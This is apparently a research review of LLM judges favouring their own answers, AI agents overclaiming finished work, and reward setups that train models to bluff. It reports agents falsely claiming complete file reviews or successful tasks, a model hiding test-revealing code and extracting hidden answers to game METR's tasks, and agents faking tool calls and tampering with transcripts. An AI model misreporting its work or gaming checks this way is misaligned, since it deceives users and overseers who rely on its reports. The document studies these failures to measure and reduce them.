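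The correction reversed the result for the news summaries. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for the worse of two summaries when it had written that summary than when another model had. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to decide which summaries were worse, so the reversal depends partly on that model's judgements.

On multiple-choice factual questions, by contrast, the strongest Llama model kept an excess of 23.3 points. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that judges may respond to a persuasive style. Judges may also be repeating the mistakes they made when answering, since the replacement answer must be wrong but need not contain the same mistake. A judge that wrongly rates option B as correct will vote for its own B more readily than for another model's C. The baseline corrects for general incompetence, but it can fail to correct for a specific error like this.

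### When other judges rank the same answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote which. The bias for an answer is the average rank it received from the seven other judges minus the rank it received from its own model. If the others put an answer fourth on average and its own model puts it second, the bias is +2.

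On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight favoured themselves, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen3.8-27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Win rates would have given a very different result because they also depend on the quality of the answers. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time because its answers were weak, but the other judges ranked those answers even lower. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but its bias was only 0.97 positions because most other judges also ranked its answers at or near the top.

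The order of presentation did not explain the bias. The scoring criteria did not explain it either, since the average was 1.26 when judges ranked 100 of the questions without any criteria. Random error is also a poor explanation. A judge that ranks more erratically than the others moves its own answers towards the middle of the list, which helps a weak model and hurts a strong one. This might account for some of the small effect in the Qwen judges, but it cannot explain why Claude Opus 5 moved its already highly ranked answers further up, or why GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up almost three positions from near the middle.

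The rest could be a difference in taste. If a model treats many references as a mark of a good clinical answer, it will write answers with many references and rank them highly. A false medical belief would have the same effect. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whether each judge or the other seven came closer to expert opinion.

In longer consultations with a simulated patient, the average bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions. It did not clearly change as conversations grew from two turns to eight.

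### Yes-or-no criteria and equally good answers

Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own answers even when they grade against a rubric. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas, and measured how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met. To cancel out general leniency, they divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

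On instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but for most of them the excess could be due to chance. The effects were clearer on programming tests, where GPT-5's ratio was about 20. This ratio may be so high because GPT-5 was right on 97% of its verdicts and made very few errors on other models' programs. A strong programmer's failures may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs of similar difficulty for the judges, GPT-5's ratio fell to about 14 on the hardest programs and 7 on easier ones. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B fell from 6 overall to between 1 and 2 on the hardest programs, which was not clearly different from 1.

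On medical criteria that require more judgement, GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4.6 points out of 100 compared with how it scored other models. The smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 extra points. But both Llama judges graded their own answers more strictly than those of unrelated models. The reference was a majority vote of five language models, since no program could check the criteria.

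Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. They recorded how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted a baseline from pairs written by other models. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked itself 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked itself 19.3% of the time against 42.2%. The baseline corrects for judges whose choices change with the order, but not fully for style, because a judge that favours bullet points will favour its own answers if they contain more of them.

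| Study | Confounds it controls | Confounds that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Better answers, through checkable tasks; order | General difficulty in judging hard questions |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Better answers; general difficulty with hard questions | Specific false beliefs; differences between wrong answers |
| Ansari and colleagues | Quality of the answer, by holding it fixed; leniency; order | Taste and false beliefs that shape both answer and verdict |
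| Pombal and colleagues | Vague criteria, in the checkable tests; leniency; difficulty, in part | Repeated mistakes; errors in the reference on medical answers |
| Yang, Hu and colleagues | Large differences in quality; order | Style; errors in the two models' quality scores |

Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict has produced mixed results. Chen and colleagues found fewer harmful votes on all three tasks. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline, the benefit was inconsistent and bias rose in several Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that with high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on instruction-following rose from 84% to 92% but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63, so it made fewer mistakes overall but the remaining ones were more concentrated on its own answers.

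### Telling the judge who wrote what

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. They had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a list of 200. The same models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the sentences were ready-made, only the choice of sentences could reveal which model had made a selection. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

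When judges did not know the source, the raw scores suggested that some strongly favoured their own selections and others strongly disfavoured theirs. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than others, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, an average self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 when they dropped two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges and allowed the bias to differ among them also found no significant average effect, but large differences between judges. There is therefore little evidence of a self-preference shared across the group, though individual judges may still have favoured or disfavoured their own selections.

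The bias returned when judges were told whose selection they were scoring. The researchers picked selections that a judge had scored almost equally and described each, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, while the true source made a difference of only 0.02 points. Compared with their earlier blind scores, six of the ten judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only did the first, GPT-5.5 only did the second, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels.

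The effect also appeared with full-length research proposals, where the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. But it lowered the feasibility score, so the label does not simply make a judge score everything higher.

Ansari and colleagues found instead that naming the model behind each answer reduced the judges' average bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on 200 of the medical questions. The wording of the labels may explain the difference, because a judge that sees "GPT-5.6 Sol" must know that this is its own name, whereas "your own selection" identifies the answer as its own directly. The medical judges were biased even with the names hidden, so anonymity is not enough when the judge can read the full text.

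Chae and colleagues take their results as evidence that recognition, rather than familiarity, explains self-preference. The labels do show that a belief about authorship can shift a score by itself. The blind test is weaker evidence against familiarity, because the sentences were ready-made and in shuffled order, so a model's own selection may not have had lower perplexity than anyone else's.

### Preference leakage

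A judge can also favour text that it did not write. *Preference leakage* occurs when a judge overrates a model because that model was trained on data written by the judge or a related model. Developers often have a strong model write thousands of example answers and train a smaller model on them. The smaller model picks up the strong model's phrasing, what it tends to include in an answer and some of its mistakes. If the strong model then serves as the judge, it may overrate the smaller model's answers because they resemble its own or contain errors it would also make, even though the two models have different weights.

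A developer could test whether judges favour models trained on their own answers by training two copies of the same small model, one on answers from model A and the other on answers from model B. A and B then both judge the two students' answers. Suppose A picks its own student in 60% of comparisons, while B picks A's student in only 45%. Both judges see the same answers, so answer quality cannot explain the 15-point gap. At least one judge favours its own student, though the gap does not show which. Pombal and colleagues cite 2025 work by Li and colleagues that found such a preference for models trained on a judge's synthetic data.

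Researchers can detect a judge's preference for related models more easily than they can explain it. Pombal and colleagues measured how judges treated other models from their own family, leaving out the judges' own answers. On the programming tests, gpt-oss-120B wrongly passed GPT-5's failures about nine times as often as it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, a higher ratio than for its own failures. Shared training data, similar training methods or the difficulty of spotting a strong model's errors might explain this. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has a design that can separate some of these explanations. Its judges never score their own outputs, and it records the probability each judge assigns to every answer, to measure how much of the family preference can be explained by familiarity.

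Leakage can also hide self-preference by biasing the verdicts a judge is compared against. In the medical study, the seven other models each judge was compared with included one from its own family. If that model also overrated the judge's answer, the true bias would be larger than the measured one. Pombal and colleagues checked for this in their own data by removing GPT-5's family from the panel that supplied the reference verdicts on medical answers, and GPT-5's self-preference ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

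### What the evidence supports

The studies indicate that some language-model judges are biased towards their own answers, but in most cases the bias is smaller than early measurements implied. Its size and direction vary, so a figure for one judge on one task is a poor guide to another. Part of the apparent preference arises because the judge's own answers are better, and part because the judge can't reliably assess answers to hard questions.

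There is weaker evidence that judges favour their own answers *because* they recognise them. Labelling an answer as the judge's own can produce this effect, but judges that see no labels may be responding to familiar wording, shared taste or a repeated mistake. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to compare a judge's wrong answer with another model's answer that contains the same mistake and has similar perplexity. None of these studies uses both controls.

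For leaderboard readers, whether the bias could change the order matters more than its cause. Claude Opus 5 would have come first in the medical rankings without its own vote. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other seven judges ranked them at about 4.7. If it had been the only judge, it would have moved itself from the middle of the list to near the top.

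## Agents that report their own work as finished

The judges in those studies read the answers they scored, but a user who reads only an agent's closing message relies on the agent to judge its own work. An agent that stops and writes "done" has decided what the task requires and that its work meets those requirements.

Doing a task and judging that it is done are separate abilities. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured both in simulated houses. Twenty models each steered a robot that saw only through its own camera, on tasks such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. The models weren't told whether their actions had worked, and they had to end each task with a report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B left the house in the right state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of attempts. Doubao both reached the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1%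 of attempts, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%, because it often kept acting after reaching the goal until it ran out of steps. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more prone to making false reports. Telling the models whether each action had worked helped them complete more tasks but improved only some models' reports.

### What counts as overclaiming

*Overclaiming* means reporting work as done when the agent's own transcript shows that it was not. The transcript contains everything the agent did, including the files it opened, the commands it ran and the results it got back.

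Suppose a user asks an agent to check 50 invoices and it opens only 40. Reporting "I checked all 50" would be an overclaim, even if the other ten invoices happen to be correct, while "I checked 40 and did not get to the rest" would be an honest report of failure. An overclaim differs from a hallucination, which is usually a false statement about the material or the world, such as a tax rule that doesn't exist. The user would check the tax rule against the tax code, but would need the agent's own log to catch the overclaim.

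To deceive deliberately, the agent would also have to know about the ten unopened invoices and want the user to believe it had checked them. A careless overclaim could use exactly the same words, so the log can prove the overclaim without settling whether the agent meant to deceive. An agent can also mislead without saying anything false, by summarising 40 invoices and not mentioning the other ten.

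### Five reviews with unread files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test of this behavior. Each of its five tasks is to write a one-page brief on a large collection of files. The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each collection.

| Task | Files that count | Example of a planted defect |
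|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review the security of a company's infrastructure | 100 | A fraud alarm triggers no response |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | A check on a batch of accounts covers only the first |
| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
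| Plan a software team's next round of work | 519 | A backup job reports success while failing |

The tasks are long but feasible. Every collection fits within the amount of text each model can take in at once, and the researchers did not break any tools or hide any files. They asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review, so an agent that doesn't mention unread files has left part of the request unanswered.

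Twelve models took part. Eight were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each running in its own company's coding software, and four were open-weight models running in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews on security grounds, which left 1,140 runs.

To measure reading, a program first listed the lines that appear in only one file of the collection. It counted a file as read if at least one of that file's unique lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools, but not if only the file's name did. The rule is generous because one line counts as reading the whole file, and lines read by any helper agents count too. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of files the agent had and hadn't read.

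In 774 runs, or 67.9%, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of run misleading. They make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 55% of all runs.

The models gave misleading reports in 59.0% (Claude Opus 5) to 96.2% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of their incomplete runs, either by falsely claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but it did not mention the gap in another 54. Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 incomplete runs and made a false claim in the other 36. Counting only false claims would have ranked Grok as the most honest model.

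A language model sorted the reports, and it came from the same company as three of the models tested, so it could have been lenient towards them. The number of unread files doesn't depend on its judgement. But the researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made them harder for Claude models. Small differences between companies therefore mean little.

When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% when they had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. The misses depended on whether the agent had read the relevant lines, not on the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% of the rest.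 A false claim still gives the user a reason to stop looking, when an admission would have warned them to look further.

These rates apply to large, scattered collections of files. Smaller and simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the researchers made the tasks more demanding. The generous rule for what counts as reading a file, however, lowers the rates. Of the runs that counted as having read every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

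### Delegating to helper agents

Many agents can start *subagents*, helpers that each handle part of a task and report back. Subagents should help with a review of hundreds of files. Smyth and colleagues tested whether they do in another 1,200 runs with three Claude and three GPT models, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

With subagents, the share of runs that covered every file rose from 43% to 67.5%, and the share of planted defects that appeared in the final brief rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the runs that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This last increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already above 90%.

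Out of 600 runs in each condition, subagents reduced misleading reports from 276 to 183, but they also reduced honest admissions from 66 to 12. A user who requires subagents will therefore almost never hear about a gap that remains.

One possible reason for a false report of finished work is that the main agent receives only what its subagents report. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. The evidence against a claim may be in a subagent's transcript that the main agent never read. The false report would then be closer to an honest mistake than to an overclaim, though the user would be just as badly informed.

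### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues studied how common false reports are in ordinary work, which a benchmark designed to provoke overclaiming can't show. They took a random sample of real sessions between software developers and coding agents, chose one report from each, and compared its claims with the record of what the agent had done up to then. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

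A report counts as "unfaithful" if it makes any claim about the work that the record contradicts or doesn't support, so one overconfident sentence in a long report is enough. This category is broader than overclaiming, which makes the figure hard to compare with those from OverclaimBench.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted these into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

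- *Overstated success* (69.3%): the agent says that the work is complete or will function, but the record doesn't establish this.
- *Misreported observations* (13.3%): the agent gives a wrong count, describes an action it didn't take, or misstates the result of a check.
- *Faulty technical explanations* (12.4%): the agent presents a guess about a cause as fact, or states a false rule about how a tool works.
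- *Misattributed evidence* (8.3%): the agent credits real work or a real result to the wrong thing, such as a health check on the old version of a program to the new one.

In one case of overstated success, a user asked an agent to resolve the conflicts in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared program. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the main project instead of the contributor's separate copy, which the pull request drew on. The agent had completed every step it listed, but the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts.

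These cases are harder to catch than invented work because a user who spot-checks the report will find true statements. The 69.3% may overstate how common this category is, since users are probably more likely to notice that a program still doesn't work than that an explanation of why it broke is wrong.

After a challenge, resolving the problem took an average of 4.29 more user messages and 12.71 minutes of the agent's working time. The median time was only 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raised the average. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Excluding the complaint that started each exchange, the figure was still 30.71%. The times exclude what users spent discovering the problem and testing the fixes. They also exclude false claims that nobody noticed, which may do more harm because people go on to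 build on them.

### Declaring a web task finished

An agent can also report success by mistake because it didn't check its work. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, using 519 tasks on seven websites that they ran. Each agent did every task twice, once on the normal site and once with a single change, such as a slow server, a misleading record or a false "Saved" message. A careful user could detect each change and work around it. The researchers scored each run from the site's database, regardless of what the agent reported.

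Six agents worked from a text version of the page. On the altered sites, four of them declared the task finished in 99–100% of runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in only about 65% of runs, but their declarations were no more reliable, since 55% and 58% of the runs they declared finished had failed.

In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop whose site had been altered to send a success message without recording the return. After submitting the return, the agent declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. It had passed the same task on the unaltered site. Across the six agents, 70% of the runs with a faked success message failed.

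People coped better with the altered sites than the agents did. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's success rate on the first attempt was 76.4% on the normal sites and 66.4% on the altered ones, a drop of 10 percentage points. The six agents' rates fell by between 17.9 and 27.6 points on the full set. Three other agents, which worked only from screenshots, declared far fewer runs finished, and two of them failed mostly by repeating the same action without making progress.

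Many of these errors fall outside the definition of overclaiming. An agent that reads "Saved" and reports that it saved the file has a record that supports its claim. Yin and colleagues also count a run as declared finished whenever the agent ends it, even if the agent doesn't claim success. So their results mostly concern the agents' judgment that they were finished, rather than what they reported. The agents treated a message on the page as enough evidence to stop when they could have reloaded the page to check.

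### The case that models pursue apparent success

Carelessness or limited ability could explain all of this. But in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that current models also show *apparent-success-seeking*, a broad tendency to make their work look successful, sometimes at the expense of doing it well.

The argument rests mainly on Greenblatt's own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one project, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to a new structure that would let users interrupt it. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion,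 it said it had not.

Greenblatt tried to keep the agent from stopping early by giving it a checklist and letting it exit only after it printed a sentence promising that it had completed everything. The agent sometimes printed the sentence when it wasn't true. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent sometimes blamed time constraints that did not exist, and reviewers often accepted such excuses.

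According to Greenblatt, the agents tended to skip the harder parts of a task, where failure was likely and it was hard to tell whether the work was complete. Their reports contained long lists of achievements and sometimes rows of tick marks. The agents usually admitted the gaps as soon as someone asked, so the information must have been available to them in some form. Greenblatt attributes the behaviour to a jumble of learned habits rather than a secret plan, and traces those habits mainly to how training rewards work that is hard to grade.

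Greenblatt also acknowledges limits in the post. The agents get unusually hard tasks and run for a long time without supervision, and Greenblatt can't always tell a misaligned agent from one that made an innocent mistake. Greenblatt estimates a 70% chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that it will be almost gone, but expects it to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge. That year isn't over. Five months after the post, OverclaimBench found plenty of misleading reports from newer models, though on different tasks.

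### Incompetence, habit or intent

The comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offer several more innocent explanations. An employee of an AI company accepted the examples but argued that the models follow simple habits and don't mislead people strategically. Wei Dai distinguished an AI that doesn't try hard from one that tries but isn't good enough, and thought the second might be more dangerous because its mistakes are harder to notice. Another user found that Claude started bluffing mostly after setbacks, when it seemed to treat the task as impossible. The user reported that describing failed tests as useful information and praising small steps worked surprisingly well. If encouragement can remove the behaviour, a stable wish to look successful is a less likely cause.

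Some of this behavior may be left over from the conditions of training. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of room for more text. A model might learn to do that if overrunning the limit in training meant failing the task. The head of a security company reported a related habit. When the company's AI finds no real flaws in a program, it reports trivial ones, such as a missing login on a service that was never meant to have one. It does this even though reporting no flaws would also make the task look finished.

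Other commenters thought Greenblatt had been too generous. One argued that the examples are what one would expect from models doing their best to produce whatever training would have rewarded. When asked whether today's models are sloppy because they lack ability or because they are pursuing something else, Greenblatt answered "somewhere in between".

The direction of the errors could help show why an agent misreports its work. An agent that merely loses track should sometimes deny work it has done, while one that seeks apparent success should err mostly in its own favour. Chen, Fang and colleagues found errors in both directions among their simulated robots, which suggests limited ability, at least in that setting. OverclaimBench can't distinguish the two explanations for file reviews, because it groups together all runs that covered every file, whatever the agent reported.

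Prompt confessions are weaker evidence than they look, because the question "did you complete everything?" hints that something is missing. Greenblatt mentions an agent that took a request to look for problems as a sign that there was one, and kept asking where it was. To test for this effect, someone would have to ask the same question of agents that had finished. If they also said no, the confessions would show only that agents respond to the hint in the question.

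Incompetence also predicts that more capable models should report more accurately. In the OverclaimBench experiment with subagents, Smyth and colleagues found no such trend within the Claude or GPT family when a review was incomplete. With three models in each family, this is only modest evidence against incompetence. They also found that models given a single flawed proof to check sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that they had checked every line. This fits incompetence well, because the models seem to have recognised a familiar argument instead of reading the one on the page.

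Later evidence has weakened the claim that models don't cover things up strategically. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game a security test. Some expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with those transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Those agents were falsifying the record that would expose an overclaim. This doesn't show that an agent that skips 20 files without saying so has the same aim.

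### When cheating counts as finishing

The definition of "finished" also affects how capable a model appears. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published three estimates from the same set of runs:

| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
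|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In some runs, the model METR tested hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both methods can produce a submission that the automatic checker accepts, so the task would be counted as done if nobody checked further. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

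Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two.

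Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't existed. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide range. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of METR's 228 tasks taking a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

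METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and other test scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

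## How training can reward claims that nobody checked

Greenblatt traced agents' false completion reports mainly to training that rewards hard-to-grade work. Experiments on smaller tasks show how a reward can teach a model to make claims it can't support. A model can gradually learn to bluff simply because bluffing gets more reward, even if it has no internal representation of being rewarded. A more capable model can also predict what its judge rewards and act on that prediction.

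### A verdict that pays without proof

A single failed test shows that a program is wrong, but a program can pass its tests and still have bugs. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) built a training task around this in *Honesty Is a Race*. The model reads a short Python function and a description of what it should do. If the model answers "correct", it gets a reward of *b*, whether or not the answer is true. If it answers "buggy", it has to supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. An automatic checker runs the function and a correct version on that input, and the model gets *r* if the outputs differ and nothing if they match.

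Paying for every "correct" may seem careless, but a reward based on tests does the same for every bug that the tests miss.

On a buggy program, the answer "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest attempt at a counterexample works with probability *p*, so it earns *pr* on average. The attempt earns more on average when *pr* is greater than *b*.

The training method, called GRPO, turns this difference into a change in behaviour. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and reinforces the answers that come out above zero. Suppose a group of *n* answers contains *k* bluffs and *n* − *k* attempts. The average reward is then (*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*)/*n*, and subtracting it gives

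- for a bluff: (*n* − *k*)(*b* − *pr*)/*n*
- for an attempt: *k*(*pr* − *b*)/*n*, on average.

In any group that contains both kinds of answer, training favours the attempt if *pr* exceeds *b*, and the bluff if *b* exceeds *pr*. The number of bluffs affects only how strongly it does so.

Before this training, a 3-billion-parameter coding model in the study wrote working counterexamples 73.5% of the time. Suppose *r* = 1 and half the answers in a group of eight are bluffs. If *b*, the reward for a bluff, is 0.5, the group's average reward is 0.6175. An attempt then earns 0.1175 more than that on average, while a bluff earns 0.1175 less. If *b* is 0.8, the average rises to 0.7675 and a bluff earns 0.0325 more than the average. The model is equally good at finding bugs in both cases, so raising the reward for the unchecked claim is enough to make training favour the bluff.

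### The pull of the correct programs

The simple comparison leaves out the programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer and training should reinforce it. But an update that makes the model readier to call a correct program correct can also make it readier to say the same of a buggy one. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that, for a buggy program outside the current batch, the average push towards answering "buggy" is proportional to

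W_t(p̃r − b) − sW_o c

The first part comes from the buggy programs in training and the second from the correct ones. The push is positive when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW_o c / (W_t b)

The terms have the following meanings:

- W_t and W_o measure how undecided the model still is about the buggy and the correct programs. A program that the model calls buggy with probability *h* adds *h*(1 − *h*), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0 if the verdict is always the same. A group with a unanimous verdict has nothing to teach about which verdict to give.
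- p̃ is the success rate of counterexamples, weighted by the same *h*(1 − *h*), so that undecided programs count most.
- *c* is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a correct program. In the code task this is simply *b*.
- *s* is the coupling. It compares how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one with how far an update on another buggy program moves it. It is 0 if the model treats the two kinds of program separately and 1 if it treats them all alike.

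For the coder, W_o was 1.04 times W_t and *s* was 0.89, so κ was about 0.92. Its weighted success rate was 0.67. With *r* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the left side of the condition is 1.34 and the right side is 1.92. The simple comparison favours honesty at these values, but the first training steps will push towards bluffing. With *b* = 0.8, the left side falls to 0.84, and the simple comparison also favours bluffing.

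The correct programs have less effect as the model settles on the right verdict for them, because W_o shrinks and κ falls towards zero. This leaves the simple comparison with the model's current success rate. A run that starts between the two thresholds should therefore dip and then recover, as long as the model still makes some honest attempts during the dip.

The derivation covers one small step at a time and replaces the coupling between individual programs with averages. It predicts the direction of a step but not how long a run will take to turn around.

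### What happened to the coder

Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coder at several ratios of *pr* to *b*, using its original success rate for *p*. The final figures below are from step 100, except in the last row, where training stopped at step 30.

| Ratio *pr*/*b* | Buggy programs called buggy, step 10 | Buggy programs called buggy, end | Correct programs called correct, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% |
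| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 87% | 93% | 45% |
| 1.25, buggy programs only | 92% | 100% | 0% |

At 0.95, the coder stopped reporting bugs within 20 steps and never started again. At 1.25, its bug reporting also fell to zero, but it began to recover after step 60 and was still improving when training ended. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, which sets κ to zero, bug reporting no longer dipped. But nothing in training then kept the model accurate on correct programs, and it ended up calling all of them buggy.

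Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily does similar damage. The coupling also works in the other direction, so a model trained with a strong push to report bugs also reports them in programs that have none. On a test set with equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, the coder's verdicts were right 73% of the time before training, 76.5% after training at a ratio of 2, and 69% at a ratio of 3. A second code model, Phi-3.5-mini, also began to call many correct programs buggy at a ratio of 3 but not at 2.

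Based on the measured couplings, this spillover starts at a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2. Honesty rises from the first step only above about 2.1, so a designer who wants to avoid both the dip and the false alarms has a very narrow range of ratios to choose from. Giving no reward for "correct" would not help, because both verdicts would then earn nothing on a correct program, and only the buggy programs would affect the verdict.

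### A race between bluffing and skill

Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple rule language. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model can prove that the goal follows, or list everything that does follow to show that the goal doesn't. A checker could verify either answer. They deliberately rewarded the answer "derivable" without a proof so that it would serve the same role as "correct" in the code task.

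They also tried grade-school mathematics, where a wrong answer lost points and "I don't know" was the safe choice. Collapse in this setting means that the model claims not to know answers it does know. With a penalty that put the ratio at 0.78, two runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

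The researchers count a run as collapsed if the model ends up giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases that call for it. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, though three of the code runs above 1 were still recovering when training stopped. Most runs below 1 collapsed, but some that started close to the threshold recovered.

Those recoveries happened because the checker rewards only attempts that work, so training improves the attempts. To test this, the researchers used a control lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same probability as the model's original success rate, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. At the start, the lottery and the checker gave the same average reward, but better attempts did not increase the lottery's reward.

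On the easier puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, honesty in four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Four lottery runs at the same ratio ended at 0% or 1% honesty. With the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1 even though the rewards stayed the same. In the training samples, the final success rate was about 12 points above the original model's, and only one of those points came from the model skipping hard puzzles.

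Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the attempts have to improve before the bluffs crowd them out. At a ratio of 0.80, the bluffs won in every run. Before running the harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, they recorded a prediction that each run with the checker would have a 4–13% chance of ending mostly honest and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs ended mostly honest, though they finished 20–47% honest, while the lottery runs finished at 0.2% or less.

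Random rewards did not cause collapse when the ratio was above 1, so they are enough to keep a model honest at that level. If the ratio starts slightly below 1, only a real check can prevent collapse.

### Starting generously

A developer can give the attempts time to improve if they need it. Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with a ratio well above 1, with the checker running, and lowering it once the model's success rate has improved enough to keep the new ratio above 1.

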